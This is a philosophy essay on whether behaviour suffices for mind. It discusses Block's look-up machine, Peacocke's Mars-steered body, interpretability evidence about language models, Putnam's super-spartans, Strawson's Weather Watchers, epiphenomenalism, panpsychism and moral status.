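A rock doesn't answer questions, so nobody is likely to mistake it for a thinker. In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that would be much harder to tell from one. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, was arguing against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. This view comes from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. (Block speaks of a capacity because paralysed people, and clever people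 who pretend to be stupid, don't always give sensible replies.)

To build Block's machine, a large team of programmers lists every possible hour-long typed conversation in which at least one side makes sense. To make the replies convincing, they might base them on what his Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine randomly picks a listed conversation that begins with it and types the second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine picks a conversation that begins with those three sentences and types the fourth, and so on until the hour is up.

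We can get an idea of the size of the list by supposing that a conversation has 1,000 words, and that at each word there are 20 sensible ways to continue. The number of conversations is then

20¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10¹³⁰¹.

Block's own estimate, from 100 sentences with 10¹⁵ possibilities for each, is 10¹⁵⁰⁰. There are only about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

Block also describes a smaller version, in which the programmers store only one reply to each thing the judge might say at each point, so that only the judge's choices multiply the number of possible conversations. If the judge types half of the 1,000 words, that number falls to 20⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁵⁰, which is still far too many to store. Even with one reply stored on every atom in the universe, the machine would run out of replies after the judge had typed about 60 words.

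Unlike the original rock, the machine would respond correctly even in circumstances that never arise, because it has a reply stored for everything the judge could type. Yet Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of the pun and wrote it down. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. We couldn't judge how well the man plays from these games, even if they looked brilliant.

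Block thinks the machine is unintelligent because it only searches a list, wherever its replies came from. He adds in a footnote that it would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers. He also doesn't think that a thinker has to work as we do. He imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, and whose psychology turns out to be very different from ours, and he says it would be chauvinistic to deny that they are intelligent. He rules out one way of producing sensible replies but doesn't say which others are good enough, except that they need a certain "richness" that he admits he can't define.

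#### What is missing inside

The machine seems to pass the explanatory test. "It answers as Aunt Bertha would" is a very short description, and if we know Aunt Bertha, we can use it to predict replies we haven't seen. The mechanical description is much longer because it includes the whole list. So if Block is right, something can pass the test without having beliefs.

Neal Miller's work with thirsty rats suggests a way to describe what the machine lacks. Suppose the judge has ten ways to tell Aunt Bertha that it is raining, and ten questions whose answers depend on the weather. If she has a belief about the rain, each of the ten remarks can produce it and it can affect each of the ten answers, which makes 20 links. The machine needs a separate entry for each combination of remark and question, which makes 100 entries. We can shorten our description of the machine by saying that it believes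 it is raining, but it has no single state that all the remarks produce and that affects all the answers.

The difference would show if something went wrong. Aunt Bertha might forget that it was raining but remember everything else the judge had told her. All ten of her answers about the weather would then change, while her answers about her cat would stay the same. No simple fault in the machine would have this effect. Spoiling one entry would change one answer, and if the machine lost its place in the list, the whole conversation would go wrong. So although the machine and Aunt Bertha would answer the same questions identically, they would respond differently to internal changes. A mental description usually implies something about the effects of such changes too, and when we include this, the description fits the machine much less well than it seemed to.

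Chalmers's condition about parts gives the same result. A look-up table with a record of past inputs may run every simple program that has the right outputs. But it has no separate regions that interact as the parts of Aunt Bertha's brain do, so it doesn't run the more complex program that her brain runs.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* replies to Block that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. One way to develop this reply is to point out that the machine would have no replies left if the judge kept typing for more than an hour. Block answers that people have limits too. Few could keep up a conversation for 90 years and nobody could for 500, so intelligence can't require the ability to go on forever. If we object that a person stops only because she gets tired or dies, whereas the machine runs out of replies, we are already comparing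 their internal processes.

### Does it matter that nothing so large could exist?

Block answers the objection about size by saying that the machine need only be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He thinks a single imaginary counterexample can refute a definition of intelligence. We could likewise refute a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive, without first having a theory of life.

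Block also suggests that the laws of physics may allow the machine. If matter were infinitely divisible, there would be no limit to how much we could store in a given space, and the whole list might fit inside a human head. Programmers could also save space by limiting the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words, or by having the machine imitate the many people who would get bored during a long test and stop paying attention. These savings look small compared with a number like 10⁶⁵⁰, and Block concedes that they only postpone the problem.

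Block's appeal to logical possibility has more force, but only against the constitutive reading of the explanatory test, and only if that reading makes predictive success sufficient for having a mind. It hardly affects the evidential reading. No look-up machine of this kind could fit in the universe as we know it, so a long and sensible conversation about unexpected subjects is still very good evidence that the other party is doing something cleverer than searching a list. Short conversations are weaker evidence. Block describes a real program from the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, which searched for key words such as "father" and replied with stock questions. It fooled people in short conversations, though rarely for long if they set out to test it.

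At a conference in 1978, Dennett commented on an early version of Block's paper and suggested amending the definition of intelligence to the capacity to give sensible replies while avoiding an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the resources needed. This excludes the look-up machine. Block replied that Dennett had conceded Block's main point, because the amendment imposes a condition on how the system works inside. He also asked whether intelligent systems must avoid the explosion altogether or only put it off for long enough. People may not meet the first requirement, since our own methods might also become unmanageable on long enough tasks, and some version of the look-up machine might meet the second.

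Block's first reply is fair, but his second is less convincing. A look-up machine would need a table too large for the universe to hold after about 60 words from the judge, whereas people can talk for years. "Long enough" is vague, but still precise enough to separate these cases.

#### Computing a person

Block had another example that doesn't depend on an enormous list. Imagine a computer that starts with the position and velocity of every particle in your body and calculates what each will do next, including those in your fingers as you type. It could control a robot that behaved exactly as you would. To continue for another year, it would only have to solve the same equations more times, so Dennett's amendment would not exclude it. Block thinks this computer is arguably not intelligent either, because it is only calculating the paths of particles, even when you are doing philosophy.

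He describes similar machines that calculate what your neurons will do, or what your psychological mechanisms will do according to some future theory. To support his view of the psychological machine, he replaces the computer with a small man who speaks only Chinese and has a manual in Chinese that describes your psychology. When somebody asks the robot who its favourite philosopher is, the man works out from the manual that you would make the sound "Heraclitus", and makes the robot produce it. The man understands neither the question nor the answer.

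Block says his case here is incomplete, and it is weaker than his case against the look-up machine. We can learn little about the whole system from the man's ignorance, since no single neuron in your brain understands the question either. A computer that kept the state of each of your neurons in a separate part of its memory, with each part affecting the others as your neurons do, would seem to satisfy Chalmers's condition. It would also pass the test that the look-up machine failed, because changing the states that store your belief about the rain would affect all the answers that depend on it. Block notes William Lycan's similar worry that if you were the size of a molecule and stood inside someone's brain, you might find it just as absurd that the molecules bouncing around you were producing thoughts.

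### A body steered from Mars

In *Sense and Content* (1983), Christopher Peacocke describes a body that looks and acts like a person's but has no brain. A computer on Mars receives radio signals from the body's sense organs and sends back signals that move its muscles. The computer contains a vast but finite list of what a typical person with a given history would do in response to given stimulation. We can predict the body from the intentional stance as well as we can predict anyone, but Peacocke denies that it has beliefs. When it picks up an umbrella, it does so because of the list on Mars, not because of anything it believes or wants.

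Being on Mars is not what disqualifies the computer. In Dennett's story "Where Am I?", surgeons move his brain to a vat and connect it to his body by radio, and he carries on thinking much as before. If we replaced Peacocke's computer with a human brain, the brain and the body together would have beliefs in the ordinary way. With the list, the computer and the body together are Block's machine with arms, legs and a very long radio link. (Signals take several minutes to reach Mars, so the body would also be rather slow to catch a ball.)

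Now suppose an intelligent Martian controls the body without a list. We tell the body that it is raining, and it picks up an umbrella. The belief about the rain is the Martian's, as it was with Stich's puppets, but the desire to stay dry is harder to attribute to him. He is already dry and content to stay that way. He wants the body to look as if it wants to stay dry, perhaps because he is studying how people treat strangers who carry umbrellas.

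So from the intentional stance we can predict the body's behavior by attributing a desire that nobody has. If we knew about the Martian, we could make better predictions, such as that the body would put down the umbrella if he finished his study, even if the rain got heavier. A defender of Dennett can therefore say that we attributed the wrong desire because we had not observed enough, and that success in prediction still settles the matter once we take everything into account. This answer works for the Martian because he has his own purposes, but the list has none, so we have no better set of desires to attribute and the defender has to rely on the amendment about search.

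### How much must we know about the inside?

Dennett and his critics disagree less than these examples suggest. Dennett accepts at least one condition on inner processes, and Block accepts that very different processes can produce intelligence. They differ mainly over why the condition matters. Dennett uses it to exclude methods that could not work in practice, whereas Block thinks that something using such a method would not be thinking even if the method worked perfectly.

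One argument for Dennett's side is that strict conditions on inner causes would make it an open question whether people have beliefs. If neuroscientists discovered that we all work like look-up machines, it would be strange to conclude that nobody has ever thought about anything. Block is unsure what he would say in that case. He suggests that if the word "intelligence" refers to whatever internal processing human beings do, he would have to admit that his machine was intelligent. But he compares this to asking an atheist what he would say if he turned out to be God. The atheist would have to agree that God existed in that case, but he could do so without giving up atheism.

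This reply works only if we have independent evidence about how people work, and we do. Nobody recorded our answers in advance, and a brain could not store 10⁶⁵⁰ of them. However, the reply makes humans the standard for Block's condition, which fits poorly with his willingness to count Martians as intelligent. He also considers the possibility that searching a list fails to meet a minimal requirement for intelligence, whoever does it. That would be consistent, but he would then have to accept that people might turn out not to be intelligent.

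Dennett also dismisses examples that are only logically possible. He compares them to asking whether a cow's calf would be a shark if it were identical to one, atom for atom. A biologist would assume the question was a joke, because biology is concerned only with sharks in a world where they have shark parents. Similarly, Dennett thinks we need a theory of the minds that can exist, not one that also covers everything we can describe.

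The look-up machine is impossible in practice, but we can still learn from it, just as biologists can learn about real spiders by explaining why one the size of a horse could not stand up. Asking why the machine is so large shows us that a system of reasonable size must reuse the same inner states for many purposes if it is to cope with new questions. This supports Dennett's practice of attributing beliefs from behaviour, because in the real world sufficiently varied behaviour is evidence of such states. It also explains why his critics think that the states matter, since they are what the varied behaviour is evidence for.

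Some philosophers require more than the right organisation. Dretske, for example, also requires the right history. On his account, an exact copy of Aunt Bertha that came into existence by chance would have no beliefs until it had learned something, even though it would satisfy Chalmers's condition. No experiment on Bertha and her copy would support the claim that only one of them has beliefs.

### Language models

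These arguments now apply to systems that people use every day. A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. To make chatbots such as ChatGPT, companies train a language model on a very large amount of text, then train it further to give answers that people rate highly. Because a chatbot replies sensibly to a wide range of questions, one can ask whether it is more like Aunt Bertha or more like the look-up machine.

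Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), divide the question into whether language models have inner states that represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. Nearly every theory of belief and desire requires some combination of these. Goldstein and Levinstein answer yes to the first question and say that the second is still open.

Part of their evidence comes from a small model that Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The researchers never described the board or the rules to it, but it learned to produce legal moves most of the time. They then trained a second program, called a probe, to predict from the first model's internal activity alone whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time.

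A probe could pick up information that the model never uses. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore also require that the inner states affect what the model produces, and they cite experiments in which the output depends on these states. This kind of evidence matters for Block's objection because a single inner state for a square can affect which of many later moves the model treats as legal, much as one belief about the rain affected ten of Aunt Bertha's answers.

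Critics say that language models just store text and use shallow tricks to fill the gaps. A model can't be a complete look-up machine, because even a trillion stored numbers is far fewer than the 10⁶⁵⁰ replies such a machine would need. But it might look up answers to common questions and use something like Weizenbaum's key words for the rest. Goldstein and Levinstein describe two experiments that count against this as a general account. In one, researchers trained a model on games of Othello, which always begin with one of four moves, but left out every game that began with one of the four. The model played those games as well as the others.

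The other experiment, by Nanda and colleagues, was on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. Early in training, the model got every example it had seen right but did badly on new ones, as a look-up table would. Later it developed a method that also worked on new sums, then lost the parts that had stored the answers. So the same system changed from something like Block's machine into something that calculates, and its answers to the sums it had trained on did not at first reveal this. Only testing it on new sums or examining its inner workings could. However, both experiments used a single narrow task, so they show what such systems can learn, not how a chatbot answers any particular question.

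Desires are harder to establish. Goldstein and Levinstein think the crucial question is whether a chatbot's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. Sceptics point to models that confidently say false things, or agree with contradictory premises in different conversations. Goldstein and Levinstein find that models' behaviour in games suggests the kind of planning that beliefs and desires produce, but they do not consider it decisive. This part of the question is closest to the explanatory test. If a chatbot pursued one aim today and the opposite aim in a similar conversation tomorrow, attributing a desire to it would not help us predict what it did next, however well we understood its inner representations.

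#### Whether a model means anything by "bat"

Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a language model's output has no literal meaning. Their two premises are that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meanings, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions.

Hattangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with examples. Suppose Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window," because she thinks she sees the animal there. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would judge that what she said is false, even though her listeners take her to mean the equipment. Her intention therefore seems to determine which kind of bat she was talking about. Hattangadi and Schoubye extend this to words that are not ambiguous in the same way. "Boot" can refer to part of a car in British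 English but to footwear in Canadian English, and they argue that only an intention can determine which variety somebody is speaking.

If Hattangadi and Schoubye are right, being able to make sense of a chatbot's answers is not enough to show that it means anything by them. But their second premise, that models have no such intentions, is a large part of what we wanted to find out. They argue for it partly on the grounds that models learn only from text and so have no information about the things words refer to. In reply to a similar argument, Goldstein and Levinstein say that cats are among the causes of text about cats, so there is a causal chain, though a long one, from cats to the model's inner states. They add that some models now also take in images. Hattangadi and Schoubye think their point about intentions holds even where a speaker can refer to something without direct contact, as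 we can refer to Aristotle.

Suppose a chatbot writes that a bat is stuck in the window, and we ask what to do. If it advises us to wear gloves and open the window at dusk, it is evidently treating the bat as an animal rather than a piece of sports equipment. This is some evidence that an inner state connected with the animal produced both the statement and the advice. Researchers could look for that state and test whether changing it changes the advice. Even if they found it, Hattangadi and Schoubye could say that it was not an intention to refer to the animal, but they would then need to explain what an intention does that this state does not.

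## Whether there can be mental states that explain no behaviour

Block's look-up machine is a problem for the view that predictable behaviour is enough for having a mind. The explanatory test is a different claim, that we may attribute a mental state *only if* it explains something. A creature whose pains or wishes never affected what it did might be a counterexample. Philosophers have imagined several such creatures, and some real patients come close.

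Mental states can explain things other than movement. A belief, for example, can explain another belief, a feeling, or brain activity. So if a creature's mental states explain nothing that a bystander could see, we still have to ask whether they explain anything else.

### Pain that nobody shows

Putnam (1965) attacked logical behaviourism in *Brains and Behavior*. Logical behaviourism is the doctrine that all talk about minds translates into talk about actual or possible behaviour. Its defenders had gradually retreated to the weaker claim that the meaning of "pain" guarantees some connection between being in pain and behaving in certain ways.

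Putnam imagines "super-spartans", adults who have trained for years not to wince, scream or sweat when in pain. They feel pain and dislike it as much as we do, and they occasionally admit to it in pleasant, calm voices. A behaviourist might reply that their children still cry. Putnam therefore supposes that after millions of years the children are born speaking the language, knowing the multiplication table and believing that one must not show pain. If one of them later abandoned that belief and began to groan, he might say that his pain was no worse than before. Putnam thinks it absurd to say that we could properly attribute pain to the whole species only because this one man had lived.

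In the last version, the "super-super-spartans" do not even admit to pain, and pretend not to know the word. One of them may think that he will scream if the pain goes on for another minute, and then that screaming would disgrace his family. Putnam concludes that no statement about behaviour follows from someone's being in pain, even a statement qualified by "normally" or "probably". He compares pain to a disease such as polio. The symptoms are effects of polio, and a doctor may discover that somebody has the disease but none of the textbook symptoms.

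This is a good argument against behaviourism but a much weaker one against the explanatory test. The man's pain explains why he thinks about screaming, why keeping still takes effort, and why he would groan if he changed his mind about showing pain.

Putnam also argues that outsiders could discover the pain. A characteristic spike of electrical activity in the brain would not be enough, because it could have almost any cause. Suppose, however, human brains give off waves that a fairly simple scheme decodes into English, and the decoded sentences match what ordinary people say they are thinking. If the waves from super-super-spartans decode into complaints about pain, chance is not a serious explanation. Putnam points out that we accept spectral lines in sunlight as evidence of cadmium in the sun, although nobody has heated cadmium there to check.

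Much depends on the decoding scheme being simple. Anyone could "decode" a rock's vibrations into complaints about pain by choosing a meaning for each vibration afterwards, just as someone had to keep adding lines to the table that matched a rock's states to a program in the argument Putnam published 23 years later. We have no such freedom if we work out a scheme on other people's brains and then apply it unchanged to a super-super-spartan.

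In *Why I Evince No Worry about Super-Spartans*, Schwitzgebel (2017) argues that the story should not have worried even a behaviourist. Sugar is soluble because it tends to dissolve in water. He imagines a planet with only one patch of water, which its inhabitants keep pure by using membranes and radiation beams to stop sugar cubes dissolving. We would not conclude that solubility is something other than a tendency to dissolve. The sugar still has the tendency, but something blocks it, as the super-spartans' determination blocks their winces. Schwitzgebel holds a view of this kind about belief, though not about pain. On his view, to believe that there is beer in the fridge is to be disposed to go there when one wants a beer, to be surprised if it has gone, to draw certain conclusions, and so on.

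We risk explaining away any failure as a blockage. When a reader asked Schwitzgebel how to tell a blocked disposition from a plain counterexample, Schwitzgebel replied that it depends on which cases we want a model to cover. A stricter answer is that we need independent evidence of whatever is doing the blocking. We could find the membranes around the sugar cubes and remove them, and we could ask a super-spartan about his ideology. If someone says that a stone is disposed to groan but suppresses it, we have no blocker to find or remove.

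### Creatures that never act

Super-spartans could scream if they chose to, but the Weather Watchers that the philosopher Galen Strawson describes in *Mental Reality* (1994) cannot move and have no disposition to move. They still think, feel and take a keen interest in the weather. Strawson takes all the main candidates for mental phenomena to be "in the head", so on his view a creature can have them without any disposition to move.

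His target was the idea that wanting something is a disposition to act. This is the most widely held kind of theory of desire, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009). In its more careful form, to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. But people seem to want things that no action could bring about, such as never to have been born, or for a committee to decide in their favour regardless of what they do.

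Many wants that seem to explain no behaviour still affect it in some way. In *Whimsical Desires*, Milligan (2007) describes a man who hopes his friend is right about the chemistry of a substance on a distant planet. The man has no other interest in the substance and can do nothing to make his friend's theory true, so Milligan thinks he may have a genuine desire without any disposition to act. Yet Milligan also says the man might tell his friend, "I hope you are right." If he does, his hope is part of why he says it.

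The Weather Watchers can't say anything, but a want can have effects that don't require muscles. According to Roughley's *Wanting and Affect*, someone who wants something notices information about it more readily, daydreams about it, and is often pleased or disappointed by the outcome. A Weather Watcher who wants sun will be disappointed when a gap in the clouds closes, and one who wants rain will be pleased. Their wants therefore explain other mental states and whatever brain activity goes with them, but nothing else. If we studied their brains, we might find a state that determined whether the closing gap pleased or disappointed them. It would combine with what they saw much as a rat's thirst combines with what the rat has learned.

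Weather Watchers are a problem for Bennett and Dennett, who both tie belief and desire to behaviour. Neither can say that a Weather Watcher wants sun unless "behaviour" includes what happens inside it. Widening the word is reasonable, because inner responses can also be varied and have only a goal in common. But it means that we can't always find out what a creature believes by watching what it does.

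Strawson thinks wanting is essentially connected with pleasure and displeasure. Roughley replies that Jock may want to take cold showers because he wants to be healthy, without expecting to enjoy a single shower. And if we can imagine creatures that want things but never act, Roughley sees no reason why we can't also imagine creatures that want things but never feel anything. These creatures, which he calls the Disaffected Weather Watchers, still set standards for the weather and note whether it meets them, but they do not mind either way. Roughley thinks wanting is an attitude one could express by saying "Let it be the case that", followed by whatever one wants.

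He adds that we can imagine wanting without any of its usual effects, which seems to go too far. Suppose two Disaffected Weather Watchers have exactly the same thoughts, notice the same things and have brains in the same state, but one wants sun and the other wants rain. It is very hard to say what that difference could be. Roughley's description makes sense because each creature notes whether the weather has met its own standard, and that is an effect of having the standard.

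Timothy Schroeder's theory of desire, the most unusual in the encyclopedia's list, identifies a desire with a mechanism that uses representations of the desired object to drive a form of unconscious learning. A creature could have such a desire without being able to move or feel, but the desire would still explain what the creature learned.

### Patients who cannot move

Suppose a fully paralysed woman wants a drink of water. Milligan says that paralysis does not take away a person's dispositions, and that it is frustrating partly because those dispositions lead to no action. If her nerves worked, she would reach for the glass.

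But a stone would also reach for the glass if we turned it into a thirsty person, so we have to restrict which conditions count. Strawson excludes this case by ruling that the conditions that trigger a thing's disposition can't include turning it into an agent. Milligan agrees. He is disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan and Isolde*, but a pile of the chemicals that make up his body is not, even though it would applaud if somebody arranged it into a copy of him. He thinks we need a further limit for changes to something that is already an agent. Turning the stone into a person would create the want, whereas repairing the woman's nerves would let her act on a want she already has.

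Some injuries may remove the disposition to act itself, and the encyclopedia mentions that Strawson's creatures might include real people with neurological injuries of this kind. We then can't tell what these people want from what they would do if they could move, so we have to look for other effects of their desires.

Brain scans sometimes reveal mental states in people whose behaviour shows no sign of them. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned a woman diagnosed as being in a vegetative state, and asked her to imagine playing tennis or walking round her house. The two requests produced different patterns of brain activity, which resembled those of healthy volunteers. Critics suggested that the words alone might have triggered the patterns. A later study provided stronger evidence, because a patient used the two kinds of imagining to answer yes-or-no questions. This method is a cruder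 version of Putnam's decoding scheme, with two signals instead of the whole of English. The hypothesis that the patient understood the questions and was trying to answer them explains the pattern of answers better than an automatic reaction to the words does.

### Feelings that cause nothing

According to epiphenomenalism, the brain produces experiences, but they do not cause movements, thoughts or anything else. In 1874 T. H. Huxley compared consciousness to the whistle of a steam locomotive, which the engine produces but which does not help it run. The view appeals to people who accept that everything the body does has a sufficient physical cause but can't believe that a feeling is just a physical state.

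An epiphenomenalist can still accept the explanatory test for wanting. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, describes an account that defines desire by its role in combining with belief to produce action, not by any particular feeling. On this account, a state that doesn't play that role is not a want. But we identify pain by how it feels, and that feeling does not obviously guarantee that pain has any effects. So the epiphenomenalist can say that a woman takes an aspirin because she wants to be rid of a headache, while denying that the ache itself makes her do anything. This division would be harder to maintain if Strawson were right about the connection between wanting and pleasure, because the epiphenomenalist would then have to say that only part of wanting moves people.

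The main objection to epiphenomenalism is that it makes it hard to see how anyone could know about her own feelings. On this view, when a woman says that her head hurts, the ache does not make her say it. If we define beliefs by their causal roles, the ache does not make her believe it either. She would have said and believed the same things without any ache. Likewise, a philosopher's experiences would have no influence on a book she wrote defending epiphenomenalism.

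She could reply that the report is reliable because the same brain state produces both the ache and the report, just as a barometer can be reliable without causing storms. But we trust barometers because we have compared their readings with the weather. Nobody can compare reports of pain with pain in this way, because the pain would not cause any record of the comparison either.

A better reply is that the woman does not infer her headache from anything. She has it, so she can reasonably believe in it even if it explains nothing. This is convincing for the headache she has now, but it doesn't explain how her belief can be about the headache if the headache did nothing to produce it. It also doesn't explain how she knows about yesterday's headache, which she can only remember. The objection doesn't show that epiphenomenalism is contradictory, but it is a strong reason to prefer a view on which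 pain makes people complain of pain.

If feelings caused nothing, the fact that a stone shows none would not be evidence that it has none. An epiphenomenalist has to rely on physical similarity instead. Putnam suggests that if a creature is like a human in pain in every respect we know to be relevant, and we have no reason to suspect that other respects matter, we should not invent any. This rule supports attributing pain to creatures with brains like ours, but not to a stone, which has nothing that we know to accompany pain in us. It doesn't prove that the stone feels nothing.

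### Schopenhauer's stone

Spinoza asked a correspondent to imagine that a thrown stone could think as it flew through the air. It would be aware only of its own effort to keep moving, so it would believe that it was free and that it kept moving because it wanted to. Spinoza thought that people make the same mistake about themselves. The stone's thoughts explain none of its behaviour, since it would follow the same path without them.

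Arthur Schopenhauer replied that the stone would be right. He agreed with Spinoza that the stone's flight is necessary, and said the same about human actions. He attributed will to the stone because each of us knows one object, our own body, from the inside as well as the outside, and finds will there. We know everything else only from the outside, as it appears to us. Physics describes when and where forces such as gravity act, but has to take the forces themselves as given. Schopenhauer therefore proposed to understand them through the case we know best, and concluded that what appears in a stone as gravity and rigidity has the same inner nature as will in us.

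Schopenhauer used "will" to mean the single inner nature of everything, which shows itself faintly in a stone and clearly in a human being. He did not think that a stone has knowledge or motives, or that it has a smaller share of will than a person. Nor did he think that it wants to reach the ground in the ordinary sense, and he expected it to fall just as physics predicts. The weakness of his argument is that it generalises to all of nature from one example, the human body, which is hardly a typical object.

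### Panpsychism

Modern panpsychists also argue from the nature of matter, not from what stones do. Strawson, in *Realistic Monism*, starts from physicalism, which he defines as the view that every real, concrete phenomenon in the universe is physical. Experience is real, so it must be physical too. He argues that it could not have come from wholly non-experiential matter, and infers that experience is present in the basic ingredients of the world. Philip Goff emphasises that physics describes what matter does, such as how mass resists acceleration, but not what it is in itself. Our own experience is our only example of matter's inner nature, so he thinks the simplest hypothesis is that the rest of matter is similar.

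In these arguments, experience in matter is supposed to explain how the universe came to contain people with feelings, and premise 1 allows an attribution to explain that. But for the explanation to work, panpsychists have to say how the tiny experiences of an enormous number of particles add up to one person's headache, and they have not agreed on an answer.

Even if some mental states explain no behaviour, it would not follow that a stone wants anything. An electron might have some very simple experience without having a goal. Most panpsychists also deny that a rock as a whole is a subject of experience, just as we can accept that everyone in a crowd has feelings without believing that the crowd itself does.

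*On Non-Experientiality* quotes a bolder argument of Strawson's, that there is "zero observational evidence" for the existence of anything non-experiential.

*On Non-Experientiality* (2015) says that there will never be any observational evidence for non-experiential reality. But if experience in matter makes no observable difference, there is no observational evidence for experience in stones either. The case for it then rests on generalising from ourselves, and Roughley notes that Strawson repeatedly warns other philosophers not to generalise from "our own case".

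### What the cases do to the three readings

The evidential reading of the test implies that the claim that a rock has a mind is unsupported. The constitutive reading implies that the rock has no mind, and the practical reading implies only that mentioning one is useless.

The super-spartans and the Weather Watchers count against the constitutive reading only if mental states must explain overt behaviour. If explaining effects on thoughts and brains also counts, both cases are compatible with that reading. They don't refute the evidential reading, but they show that it can establish little. A visitor who could observe only the super-super-spartans' behaviour would have no good reason to attribute pain to them, but she would be wrong if she concluded that they felt none.

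Epiphenomenalism is a more serious objection. If it is true, the constitutive reading is false of feelings, and the evidential reading has an exception, because each of us has reason to believe in our own pain although it explains nothing. Schopenhauer and the panpsychists also reject the constitutive reading, since they think that matter has an inner nature beyond anything it does. They claim to have another kind of evidence, which would count against the evidential reading, but it is only as strong as their arguments about matter. None of these views helps anyone predict what a stone will do, so the practical reading still holds as long as prediction is our only purpose.

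### Moral status

We may attribute mental states for purposes other than explaining behaviour, such as avoiding harm. Many philosophers think that a thing matters morally for its own sake only if it has interests, meaning that things can go well or badly for it. They disagree about whether interests require desires or feelings.

If interests require desires, we have no reason to think a stone has any interests, and an epiphenomenalist can agree. A Weather Watcher does have interests, although it can't pursue them. So do the Disaffected Weather Watchers, but this is harder to accept, because it means a rainy day would be bad for them even though they would not mind it. Roughley's example of office cleaners makes this look doubtful. They want to empty your bin because their boss has told them to, but if you empty it yourself, they are not obviously worse off.

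If interests require feelings, the explanatory test is less reliable. A surgeon who judged super-super-spartans only by their behaviour might operate on them without an anaesthetic. So when a creature has a brain like ours, its stillness is weak evidence that it feels nothing. A stone has no brain and shows no sign of feeling. A panpsychist might still think that its particles have experiences, but would need a further argument to show that any of those experiences are pleasant or unpleasant.

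Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, has asked whether very simple physical processes deserve slight moral weight. He thinks that consciousness is a matter of degree, and that where we apply the word depends partly on what we decide to care about. He doesn't claim to have found hidden feelings in these processes. Even a tiny weight could matter because there are so many of them. A kilogram of quartz contains about 3 × 10²⁵ atoms, so if each atom had 10⁻²⁰ of the moral weight of a mouse, the stone would count for as much as 300,000 mice. At 10⁻³⁰ it would count for 0.00003 of a mouse, and we have no way to choose between these figures.

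Bennett's point about heaps applies here too, so an atom may have no mind at all rather than a very small one. And if atoms did have some moral weight, we would not know what to do for them. A mouse runs from a cat, which is good evidence that being caught is bad for it. A stone does nothing to indicate whether it would be better off falling or lying on a ledge.
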